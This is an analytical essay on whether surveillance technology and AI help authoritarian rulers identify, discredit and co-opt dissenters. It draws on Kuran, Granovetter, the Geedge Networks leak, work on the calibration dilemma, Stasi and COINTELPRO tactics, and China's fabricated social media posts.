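# Does technology help small groups suppress dissent and win over conformists, and would AI strengthen authoritarian control?

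## What does the claim say, and how can a few people rule many?

In an authoritarian state, one person or a small group rules a far larger population that has no regular way to remove them. The rulers stay in power partly by punishing opponents, partly by rewarding supporters, and partly because most people usually go along with whoever seems to be in control. As cameras, mobile phones, the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) spread, several writers began to argue that technology favours the rulers. They argue that a ruling group with modern tools can identify its few determined opponents, discredit them or frighten them off, and reward everyone else for going along, all with less and less help from other people.

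The ruling group here means the people who hold power and decide how to use it. A dissenter opposes that group and would act against it, openly or in secret. A conformist goes along with whoever seems to be in charge, whether they privately admire the government, loathe it or hardly think about it.

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four steps:

1. The ruling group finds the dissenters, including those who keep quiet.
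2. It discredits them, so that nobody listens, or deters them, so that they do not act.
3. It buys other people's compliance with money, jobs, welfare or status, which political scientists call co-optation.
4. It does all of this with few people.

Dictators have long done most of this. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) starts from research on how dictators keep power, rather than from technology, and arrives at nearly the same list. A ruler has to know what his subjects and his own elite are planning, shape what they believe (including by defaming opponents so that nobody trusts them), and steer what they do through repression and rewards. Knowing comes first, because a ruler cannot target someone with a punishment or a bribe without identifying them. The tasks also interact. In Xu Xu's theory, as Schlumberger and colleagues summarise it, digital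 surveillance allows more targeted repression (punishing chosen individuals instead of whole populations), which lowers the cost of co-optation. The more alarming versions of the claim also depend on a separate question, how many people all this work takes.

### Who has argued it, and who has argued the reverse

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that technological progress has supplied many new tools to "detect and undermine dissent", and that automated monitoring of public places and online life might make regimes far more stable than past ones. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reprints the passage in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Ord also acknowledged that the internet and encrypted messages are tools for rebellion, and that the two sides might stay in balance.

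Allan Dafoe, a researcher on the governance of AI, went further on the same page. He listed lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors, and wrote that power could shift "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders". Ord wrote mostly about finding and stopping dissenters, while Dafoe was also concerned about the last step, where leaders need the public less.

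The economist Bryan Caplan is often cited in support of the claim, but his argument supports it only in part. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) grants that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but thinks it is unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer, because such regimes were already extremely stable while their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan attributes the end of totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China to succession. Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev rose through the party and turned out to be unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He therefore worries about technologies that would screen secret sceptics out of the party, such as brain scans, or keep a leader alive indefinitely.

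This is a serious objection to the view that cameras matter most. But Caplan admits that it rests on very few cases, since he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. He also distinguishes rather sharply between surveillance and mind-reading. Ordinary surveillance can detect an official's loss of faith in the system, since he may confide in a friend by telephone or read material the regime disapproves of.

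Others have held that technology favours the ruled. Caplan cites Peter Huber, who argued in 1994 that Orwell had got the effect of technology wrong, because photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. The political scientist Larry Diamond made a similar case for digital technology in *Liberation Technology* (2010), a phrase he used for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. One of his examples is Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police in Guangzhou detained in March 2003 for lacking his papers and who died in custody after a beating. A newspaper exposed the killing, websites across China carried the story, and within months the government announced that it would close more than 800 detention centres for migrants. Diamond also reported that local officials then jailed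 the newspaper's editor, and he noted that China, Belarus and Iran had acquired impressive means to identify and punish dissenters. In a later essay, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, he warned of a "postmodern totalitarianism" fed partly by AI.

### What fear hides from a ruler

Dissenters are hard to find under a repressive government because people hide what they think, and the harsher the government, the less they say. The economist Timur Kuran named this behaviour preference falsification, which means responding to social or political pressure by stating in public an opinion that one does not hold in private.

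Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set it out as a choice that each person makes. Put political positions on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. A person has a private preference *x* somewhere on that line, the position he would take in a secret ballot, and he announces a public preference *y*. He chooses *y* to make the following sum as large as possible:

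*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*R* stands for reputation, the rewards and punishments that follow from being known to hold *y*. Backing either side does more for a person's reputation when more people already back it. *N* stands for integrity, and it shrinks as the gap between *y* and *x* widens, since lying about one's views is unpleasant. The sum omits the benefit of living under a better government. On Kuran's account, a person ignores that benefit when deciding what to say because his declaration hardly affects who governs. Where nearly everyone supports the government in public, a person who detests it will usually support it in public too.

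As a result, nobody knows how strong the government is. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. That spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would stay in power, while promising in public that the monarchy was about to collapse. Kuran found the same misjudgment before the Russian Revolution of February 1917. In his 1991 article *Now out of Never*, he also found it in Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their antipathy gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility".

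Ruling by fear creates an information problem for the ruler, because the fear that keeps people obedient also destroys the evidence about who is loyal. Caplan describes a related problem under totalitarian rule, where people are afraid to pass on any bad news because pointing out a looming disaster comes close to disloyalty. He offers this as part of the reason Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

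In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran remarked that there would be no such surprises if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads". Surveillance might let a ruler learn those preferences, but its effect depends on who else learns them. In Kuran's model, news that large numbers of people are secretly opposed can start a revolution if it reaches the public, but if only the police have it, the ruler has a chance to act first.

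Because private preferences are hidden by definition, an analyst using Kuran's theory can explain almost any sudden collapse afterwards by saying that discontent was there all along. Kuran partly concedes this weakness, warning that hindsight makes revolutions look inevitable. His theory is better at explaining why rulers are uncertain than at estimating how much danger a particular ruler faces.

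### A hundred people in a square

A ruler who knew what each person privately thought might need to deal with only a few of them. An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter makes this plausible.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts from the observation that joining a riot is less risky the more people have already joined, because the chance of arrest falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, which for protest is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 90 will wait until 90 others are protesting. The threshold depends on courage, conviction and what the person stands to lose, so two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics.

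Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are protesting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first protester begins as before but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The same happens if the person with threshold 1 is absent. The replacement raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter observes that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

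The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd protesting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the protest stops growing when it reaches a size at which *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everybody willing to join a protest of that size has already joined.

The number of protesters a ruler faces depends on which person he removes. If he removes the person with threshold 50, he still faces 50 protesters, and if he removes the one with threshold 90, he faces 90. Removing someone at random leaves about 50 on average, but removing the second person, whose threshold is 1, leaves only one. The ruler need not arrest anybody to get this result. In Granovetter's version, the second person is still in the square but slightly more cautious. The ruler could deter that person with a police warning, discredit the first protester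 with a rumour that he is a crook, or buy off the second person with a job he would hate to lose. All three methods can work by raising a few thresholds slightly.

Most people in this square are conformists, the people with high thresholds. One broken window leads to an uprising if they join in and fizzles if they don't, though their opinions are the same in both cases. Diamond's account of Charter 08, a Chinese manifesto for democratic reform, looks much like this process stalling partway. The manifesto appeared in December 2008 with a little over 300 signatures, mostly from intellectuals and activists. Within a month more than 5,000 others had signed, including factory workers and farmers, as people with no record of opposition saw others sign. Officials shut the blogs that were spreading it.

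Kuran's model combines the thresholds with the hidden opinions. In one of his illustrations, nobody publicly opposes the government, and this is stable. If people came to expect that more than half would side with the opposition, more and more would switch until 80 per cent had done so. If they expected less than half, the switching would die out. In a second illustration, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, for example with money from abroad. Now everyone switches if people expect more than 20 per cent to side with the opposition. In both cases, an observer would at first see no public opposition.

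The example of the square is fragile, and it doesn't show that one arrest can generally stop a revolution. If there were two people at each threshold instead of one, removing any single person would change almost nothing, because the ruler would have to find both of the people willing to start. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. If somebody occasionally joins a little before his threshold is reached, the protest can keep growing despite a missing person. Granovetter also treats thresholds as fixed, but a real arrest may change them. It may frighten onlookers, which raises their thresholds as the ruler intended, or enrage them, which lowers their thresholds.

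These cautions leave a more modest claim. Protest depends heavily on the people who would join early, and there are usually few of them. A ruler who can identify them gets much more from each act of repression than one who cannot.

### Two meanings of "small group"

None of this yet shows that a few people could rule many. "A small group with technology" can mean two very different things, which are easy to confuse in arguments about AI and dictatorship.

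A "small group" can mean a small office that serves a large state. For example, thirty analysts with good software might do work that once occupied thousands of informers and clerks, and pass the names of dissenters to an ordinary police force. The state still has an army, courts, prisons and a tax authority, all staffed by people who keep turning up for work. The term can also mean a group that rules without wide cooperation, and would go on ruling even if most of those people stopped turning up.

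Twentieth-century dictatorships needed many people to maintain control. The Soviet government jailed only a few thousand dissidents each year, but it relied on a mass party and a state-run economy to do so. Early digital control was labour-intensive too. Diamond reported in 2010 that China had 50,000 internet police and paid a quarter of a million people to post favourable comments and report hostile ones. Software that did their work would save many salaries, but the rest of the Chinese state would depend on its staff as much as before.

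One way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders refuse to do so. A perfect list of dissenters is of little use if nobody will arrest them. In early 1917, observers of Russia thought a revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation, and they believed the army was loyal to the Tsar. Kuran credits David Hume with the observation that the power to rule rests on opinion. In Kuran's model, the opinion of a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than that of a peasant in an isolated region. A small but influential part of the population can therefore carry out a revolution, and many of those people are likely to work for the government.

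So a finding that surveillance has become cheaper supports the idea of the small office. Supporting the larger idea would require evidence that machines can replace obedient enforcers and the conformists who grow the food and run the power stations. Of the tools on Dafoe's list, autonomous weapons are the most directly relevant to that. With lie detectors and sensors, a ruler could identify which officers are likely to refuse an order, but he would still need other officers to replace them.

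## How well can technology find dissenters?

To find dissenters, a small office collects data about people, links the data to individuals, scores them by how threatening they seem, and passes the names of the highest scorers to the police. Technology has improved some of these steps far more than others. How well it works also depends heavily on whether the police are looking for someone who has already done something or someone who might.

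### From a camera to a police officer

Collecting data has become easy. In 2023 Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices feeding a single storage and processing centre, according to the journalist Andrei Zakharov, cited in Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*. Mobile networks log which masts a phone is near and which numbers it calls, and social media companies hold people's posts and lists of friends. Much of this data exists for ordinary reasons. Moscow Metro passengers, for example, can pay their fares with their faces, through a system called Sfera. Police have used the same system to identify people who had joined anti-government protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. According to the study it summarises, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI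 has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

Police need to match the faces recorded by cameras and the phones recorded by masts to names and addresses. Software can compare a face with passport photographs, look up a phone's registered owner, and connect a social media account to the phone number its user signed up with. Zakharov dates Moscow's collection of comprehensive data on its residents to 2014, and describes how the city has used AI to combine different agencies' records in one database. Mistakes in identification carry through to every later step. For example, if a man lends his phone to a cousin who takes it to a meeting of activists, police records will wrongly place him there.

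Once the police have a file on everybody, they need a way to decide which files to read. One way is to score each person. The score can be a simple count, such as the number of calls to known activists, or the output of a statistical model fitted to past cases. In Xinjiang, the region of western China that is home to most Uyghurs, the authorities use a scoring system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It automatically assesses a person's "risk" and prompts detention, interrogation or "re-education", according to the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026).

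Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that detecting dissenters does not guarantee enforcement, because the people a regime relies on to act against them can shirk, defect or disobey.

### Finding someone who has already acted

In two cases, Russian authorities identified people after they had written political graffiti. In Astrakhan, a pensioner named Yuri wrote "No to War" in red marker on buildings. Global Voices reports that the authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom. In Stavropol, a schoolgirl wrote the surname of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop and received 70 hours of compulsory work. Officers from the Center for Combating Extremism were monitoring the district, so it is less clear what part software played in her case.

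Police detained the schoolgirl on 16 February 2025, the first anniversary of Navalny's death, although Global Voices places her case in 2026. The human rights group OVD-Info (2025) and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian schoolgirl sentenced to community service for Navalny bus stop graffiti* (2025) reported her sentence that October. The pensioner's case seems to be the one in Caucasian Knot's *Pensioner from Astrakhan sentenced for pacifist statements* (2024). Russia was therefore using these methods against people who wrote messages in marker pen well before the latest AI models came out.

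Russian police used video surveillance against demonstrators after protests in 2021. They arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally, and he was sentenced to four years in a penal colony and paroled after a year and a half. Global Voices calls his the first case in Russia in which analysis of video surveillance led to arrests. Democracies also use facial recognition at protests. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes Brazil and the United Kingdom among its examples.

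Police can often find someone who has already acted even if their software makes mistakes. Suppose the software compares one face from a rally with photographs of 10 million adults, and wrongly matches one adult in every 100,000. It will return about 100 wrong people along with the right one. But the police know where and when the picture was taken, and they can check which of these people's phones were nearby. If only one adult in 100 was in that part of the city at the time, about one wrong match will remain along with the right person. An officer can then compare their coats with the one in the picture, or ask them both where they were.

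Police can also frighten many protesters without finding all of them. If cameras get a usable picture of 80 per cent of the protesters, software correctly names 90 per cent of those, and officers track down 90 per cent of the people named, police will reach about 65 per cent of the crowd. The government can then take its time choosing which of them to punish.

This kind of search can't find someone who has not yet done anything. In Granovetter's square, the ruler would most like to deal with the person who will join second before the protest starts, but there is no footage of her yet. If she hides her opinions, as people under repressive governments tend to, her public statements will look much like a conformist's.

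### Predicting who will act

The best-documented attempt to find such people comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to filter and monitor its internet. In September 2025, the company's internal files appeared online, including about 100,000 documents. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) analysed the minutes and progress reports of Geedge's research teams.

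The researchers wanted to use large language models, AI systems that can read and classify text, to analyse the data that Geedge's equipment intercepts, including location histories, social ties and browsing activity. They discussed linking large numbers of people's physical movements to their online activity in real time, and building behavioural profiles of individuals they considered "harmful". Meeting records quoted in NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* include the aim to "identify their intent". Benson and Goldstein conclude that the purpose was to anticipate what people would do next, and with whom.

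Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, described the predictive project in 2026 as apparently still at the research stage. NDTV Profit, relaying a New York Times report, found no evidence that Geedge had deployed it. The team worked on profiles in the first months of 2024. Later that year it ran short of advanced chips and turned towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores people, devices and places as points and the recorded connections between them as lines. Such a graph is useful for listing everyone who has been in contact with a known activist, but much less useful for working out what any of them intend.

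Minutes and progress reports are good evidence of what the researchers were trying to build, but not of whether it would have worked. Benson and Goldstein write that the system may be less accurate than its designers hoped. Their paper argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger. They also expect that an inaccurate system could do a lot of harm, because it would lead the state to harmless people and make ordinary life frightening.

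Officials in Xinjiang have acted on automatic risk assessments for years, and Campaign for Uyghurs describes the result as a move from punishing acts to policing identity, belief and possible future behaviour. A government willing to detain very large numbers of people from a minority it distrusts can use a crude system, because it hardly minds when the system is wrong. We can therefore infer little about how well Xinjiang's platform predicts from the fact that officials use it.

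### Ten million adults and ten thousand organisers

Organisers of protests are rare, and this makes prediction much harder than the accuracy of a system would suggest.

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 would organise against the government if they got the chance. A system catches 90 per cent of these organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990,000 adults. It therefore flags 9,000 organisers and 99,900 other people. The police receive a list of 108,900 names, about 8 per cent of which belong to organisers.

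A harmless person on the list is a false positive, and an organiser missing from it is a false negative. The police can reduce false positives by requiring a higher score before they flag anyone. Suppose this stricter setting catches 60 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The list now has 6,000 organisers and 9,990 harmless people, so about 38 per cent of the people on it are organisers. However, it misses 4,000 organisers, compared with 1,000 under the looser setting.

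In general, let *b* be the share of adults who are organisers, *s* the share of organisers whom the system catches, and *f* the share of everybody else whom it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

When *b* is as small as one in a thousand, the share of flags that are right depends almost entirely on *f*. If a system catches 90 per cent of the organisers, it can wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of everyone else, or one harmless person in 1,100, for half of its flags to be right.

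With 8 per cent of its names correct, the list is roughly 80 times better than picking names at random, which would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. It would help a police force that had no idea where to look. But it would be a very poor list of people to arrest, because the police would have to take in more than one adult in every hundred, and most of those arrested would have friends and relatives who knew they had done nothing.

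The percentages in this example are invented, and a real government would have trouble measuring its own. If the police arrest a woman because of her score, they never learn whether she would have organised anything. If they leave a man with a low score alone and he stays at home, they can't tell whether he is loyal or waiting for a chance to act. They find out about false negatives mostly when a protest has already begun, and they may never find out about false positives. An agency that counts every arrest as a success will therefore overestimate how accurate its system is.

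### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the choice between the loose setting and the strict one "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A ruler who lowers the threshold for suspicion catches more of his opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against him. If he raises it, he protects his legitimacy but leaves blind spots that his opponents can use. They argue that updates, extra data and better engineering will not remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures.

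Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China's government swings between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on whether they keep things stable, so the officials treat many people as possible dissenters. Citizens respond with masks, coded language and private chats. If the crackdown causes a backlash, Beijing steps in, loosens the rules and uses propaganda to repair the damage. It tightens the rules again at the next sensitive moment.

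They also describe China's national registry of algorithms. Since March 2022, the country's internet regulator has required large platforms to file details of any recommendation system that can affect public opinion or "social mobilization", and to update the filing when the system changes. They take the registry as a sign of a constant struggle over how much error the government can tolerate. But it can easily be read more narrowly, as evidence that Beijing cares what platforms recommend to their users. That is a different issue from how suspicious a citizen must look before the police visit him.

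Their main example is the end of zero-covid. For nearly three years local officials enforced strict lockdowns in the name of public health. In November 2022 protests against the restrictions broke out across China. They became known as the White Paper protests because demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any words to forbid. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules. The University of Georgia's summary of the research, *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, makes the stronger claim that monitoring systems flagged enormous portions of the population as potential risks and that this produced unrest.

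This was probably not a failure of prediction. The covid systems flagged people who might be carrying a virus, which has nothing to do with whether they would organise a protest. Even if everyone flagged really had met an infected person, officials would still have locked people in their homes for long periods, and those people would still have been angry. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* traces the protests to months of mounting frustration with the policy itself. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention economic and administrative strain as a reason for the easing, and that strain also came from the policy.

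Their best reply would be that the same officials, with the same incentives, run both kinds of system. A local official who locks down a whole district because one missed infection could end his career will probably flag a whole circle of friends if one missed protest could end it too. This seems right to me as an account of bureaucracies, but it is an analogy, and the case doesn't show a government deciding to flag fewer people as political suspects because it had flagged too many harmless ones.

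The protests do reveal a different weakness, since they spread despite heavy censorship and surveillance. PRIO describes the movement as decentralised. The 10,000 organisers in the example above are a fixed group, and a good enough system could in principle find them in advance. But many of the people who mattered in November 2022 may have been conformists until that week. Their thresholds were low enough for them to join once others were on the street, and their records may have shown nothing unusual before then.

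### Checking before arresting

The calibration dilemma is worst if police arrest everyone who is flagged. A competent force can instead use the list as a starting point for investigation.

Suppose an officer reads each of the 108,900 files from the loose setting and clears the people who seem harmless. If this second check keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, 8,100 organisers and 4,995 harmless people remain. About 62 per cent of the people still flagged are then organisers.

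| Method | Organisers on the list | Organisers missed | Harmless people on the list | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Strict setting | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,990 | 38% |
| Loose setting, then a second check | 8,100 | 1,900 | 4,995 | 62% |

The two-stage method makes fewer errors of both kinds than the strict setting does. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a ruler who only adjusts a threshold must accept more of one error to get less of the other, but adding new information can reduce both. Better engineering may therefore make the dilemma much less severe without eliminating it.

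The figure of 62 per cent holds only if the two checks make independent errors, meaning that harmless people flagged by the system are no more likely than other harmless people to fail the second check. They may well be more likely. If the system flags a human rights lawyer because she telephones activists, meets them and attends their trials, an officer who reads the same records will find her suspicious for the same reasons. If the second check kept 30 per cent of the false flags instead of 5 per cent, 29,970 harmless people would stay on the list and only about 21 per cent of the names would be right.

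A second check is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as an informer's report or a conversation with the suspect, but it takes more work. Even at one hour per name, 108,900 checks would occupy about 60 officers for a year. Officers worried about their careers are also likely to keep too many people on the list, because they may later have to explain clearing a future organiser but probably won't have to explain keeping a harmless person.

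The police can also warn people instead of arresting them. In Granovetter's example, making the second person slightly more cautious was enough to stop the protest, and a telephone call from an officer might have that effect. Wrongly warning a harmless person does a government much less damage than wrongly jailing her. But a government that warned everyone on the loose list would tell nearly 100,000 harmless people that it suspects them, and would alert 9,000 organisers, who could then change their phones.

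### Deterrence without much accuracy

A government may be able to deter a lot of dissent with a system that is usually wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which rulers benefit when citizens believe that AI sees everything, whether or not it does. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.) *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a formal model in which each person decides how much dissent to express based on how much he wants to dissent, how bold he is, and how likely he thinks punishment is. If people overestimate the risk of punishment, they will censor themselves more than they would if they knew the real risk.

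A system can deter people from organising even when most of those it flags are harmless. In the numerical example, only 8 per cent of the loose setting's flags are right, which matters to the police who have to deal with the list. But for a woman deciding whether to become an organiser, becoming one would raise her chance of being flagged from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, which gives her a strong reason to stay at home.

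That incentive weakens as more people are wrongly flagged. If the police pick people up more or less at random, keeping quiet offers little protection, and someone who expects trouble either way may decide they might as well protest. So a ruler who wants to deter dissent has a reason to avoid false positives even if they don't anger the public.

Anastasopoulos and Lian advise democratic activists to call the bluff by explaining how easily people can evade these systems. This seems like good advice about systems that try to predict dissent, since there is little evidence that anyone can do that well. But it would be bad advice about Moscow's cameras, given that police were at Yesenov's door within a day. Global Voices observes that a state has less need to show force once citizens know it can identify them afterwards.

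### What self-censorship does to the data

A statistical model learns from examples, and repression makes the most useful examples scarce. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so their data contains less information about their views. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression makes AI a worse tool of repression.

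Yang tested the idea on censorship by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had built (Farrell, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, 2023). AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when a government most needs censorship to work. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) attributes this larger drop to people revealing what they really think during a crisis.

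More data from the same censored source barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because people there had freely written what Weibo users kept to themselves. But Farrell notes that people outside China don't have quite the conversation that people inside it would have if they could.

Users who do speak up make themselves harder to detect by changing their language. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes how people keep inventing homophones, euphemisms and puns to get past the censors. Some protesters have even held up blank sheets of paper.

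How much of this applies to finding dissenters is less certain, because Yang studied the censorship of posts, not the prediction of what people will do. People can censor what they write more easily than they can hide where they go. A man who never writes about politics may still carry his phone to the flat where his friends meet each week, which leaves the kind of record that interested Geedge's researchers. Self-censorship probably affects location and contact data less than text, though that could change if dissenters learn to leave their phones at home.

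Yang's own results also suggest a way around the problem when the data is text. Large language models train on a huge amount of writing from open societies, so their training data will include many of the complaints and jokes missing from a censored site. In a later article, *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang (2023) argues that autocracies have the advantage here because they can take valuable data from democracies, while democracies get data tainted by repression.

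A system for predicting individuals would most need examples of people who later became organisers, and foreign data can't supply these. The police have records only of those they noticed. A model fitted to these records will flag people who resemble the dissenters the police already caught, and it may miss the careful ones. Farrell and two colleagues, Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace, had earlier argued that such biases would be worse in authoritarian states, where officials manipulate politically important data and few people are free to point out the mistakes. Farrell admits that these were claims about what is plausible, not tested findings. But such a bias could easily reinforce itself. An officer who questions a student because of her high score adds the interview to her file, which raises her score the next time the system runs.

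## Can technology discredit and isolate opponents without arresting them?

A government that has identified a dissenter doesn't have to arrest her. Arrests anger people, and a trial gives the accused an audience. If her friends stop trusting her, or if nobody hears her, she can stay free and still achieve nothing.

Police can discredit or isolate an opponent without arresting her in several ways. They can make members of her group suspect one another, so that they stop sharing plans. They can damage her reputation among outsiders, who will then refuse to join anything she leads. They can ignore her and bury her message under other material. They can also give the impression that hardly anybody agrees with her, which keeps people who were waiting for others to join at home. Breaking up a circle of friends takes a few well-placed lies, while burying a message on a busy website takes thousands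 of posts, so a technology that helps with one may do little for the other.

### Letters, rumours and forged papers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, called discrediting and isolating opponents *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Under Directive 1/76, issued in January 1976, officers were to destroy a person's reputation by mixing damaging facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They were also to arrange failures in people's careers and social lives, and to stir up suspicion inside groups. Their tools included anonymous letters, rumours and compromising photographs. East Germany had signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included promises on human rights, in 1975, and political trials embarrassed a government that wanted recognition from the West.

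Stasi officers did great damage to individuals, many of whom learned who had caused their misfortunes only when the files opened in 1992. The effect of decomposition on the opposition as a whole is much harder to judge, because the state was also jailing activists and expelling them to West Germany. By 1989 Stasi informers had certainly reached the opposition's leadership. They included Ibrahim Böhme, who helped found the East German Social Democrats that October, and Wolfgang Schnur, who led another new party, Democratic Awakening. Yet about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, and most of them belonged to no opposition group that the Stasi could have broken up.

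The FBI ran a comparable programme, COINTELPRO, from 1956 to 1971, against American communists, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and the student left. In *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1979) sorted such methods by their intended effect on a movement. To damage reputations, agents planted hostile articles about the Poor People's Campaign and offered journalists supposed details of Martin Luther King's sex life. To discourage recruits, they wrote anonymously to the parents of two students involved in a hunger strike against the Vietnam War. Before large demonstrations in Chicago and Washington, they filled in housing forms with made-up addresses, which sent visiting protesters across the city in search of somewhere to stay.

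William Albertson had belonged to the Communist Party for almost thirty years when the FBI planted forged papers that made him look like its informer. The party expelled him. His friends shunned him, he couldn't find work, and someone burned his home. In a memo, the FBI claimed that the operation had crippled the party's organisation in New York. It later asked Albertson to become a real informer, and he refused.

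FBI memos are poor evidence of what the programme achieved, because agents wanted credit for results. One agent wrote to the director, J. Edgar Hoover, about shootings and beatings in San Diego, where the Bureau had been encouraging rival black groups to fight. He conceded that the violence could not be credited to any specific action, but still attributed "a substantial amount of unrest" to the programme.

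Marx made a rougher but more independent comparison, asking whether each movement reached its goals and kept its organisation going. The Klan, the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party and the Black Panthers failed to reach their goals, and most of them got weaker. The antiwar, student and moderate civil rights movements held or gained strength until they had won their main goals, although the government tried to damage the antiwar and student movements on a scale that Marx calls unprecedented in American history. He suggests that the groups that declined couldn't draw wide public sympathy because they were ideologically extreme and recruited from the margins of society.

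This comparison can't establish that the FBI caused the decline. Hoover privately knew how weak the Communist Party was, and when its membership fell sharply, the Bureau stopped giving out the figures. But the pattern fits East Germany. Forged letters can wreck a small group whose members depend on one another, but do much less damage to a movement that strangers are willing to join.

Marx also thought that the FBI relied on dirty tricks partly because harsher methods were too risky. He wrote that police in most other countries used threats, arrests and violence, which were more effective. A dictatorship that can jail people with little risk may therefore use discrediting alongside arrests rather than instead of them.

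### Changing the subject

Governments also face online criticism from people their police don't know, and they can't send forged letters to all of those people's friends. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. Staff at more than 200 government agencies had been writing social media posts as if they were ordinary citizens, and sending copies to the office to claim credit. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 of these posts from the emails. Chinese internet users call the writers the "50-cent party", after a rumoured fee for each post, but the researchers found no evidence of such a fee. They also looked for bots and found none.

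King and colleagues found no arguments in a random sample of 200 of these people's leaked posts, although nearly all journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. About 80 per cent of the full set of leaked posts was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14 per cent was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Posts from accounts that the researchers identified in a sample of 100 other counties had a similar mix, with 64 per cent cheerleading and 4 per cent argument.

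The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent round an email at 5.30 p.m. describing them as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city government about hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might bring crowds onto the streets. Posts on other subjects, such as martyrs, can do this because they give people something else to read, while arguing with critics draws attention to the criticism.

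Their best-known number, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is extrapolated from this one district. The emails contained 30,215 posts from a single year. Only 202 of the 1,031 suspicious accounts the researchers had found in Zhanggong appeared in the emails, so they multiplied by about five and got 154,216 posts, or roughly one for every two internet users in the district. They then scaled this up to Jiangxi province and from there to all of China, but they counted about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi at one step and 14.7 million at the next, which raises the total. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million users would give about 328 million. Both figures would be too high if Zhanggong's officials were unusually active.

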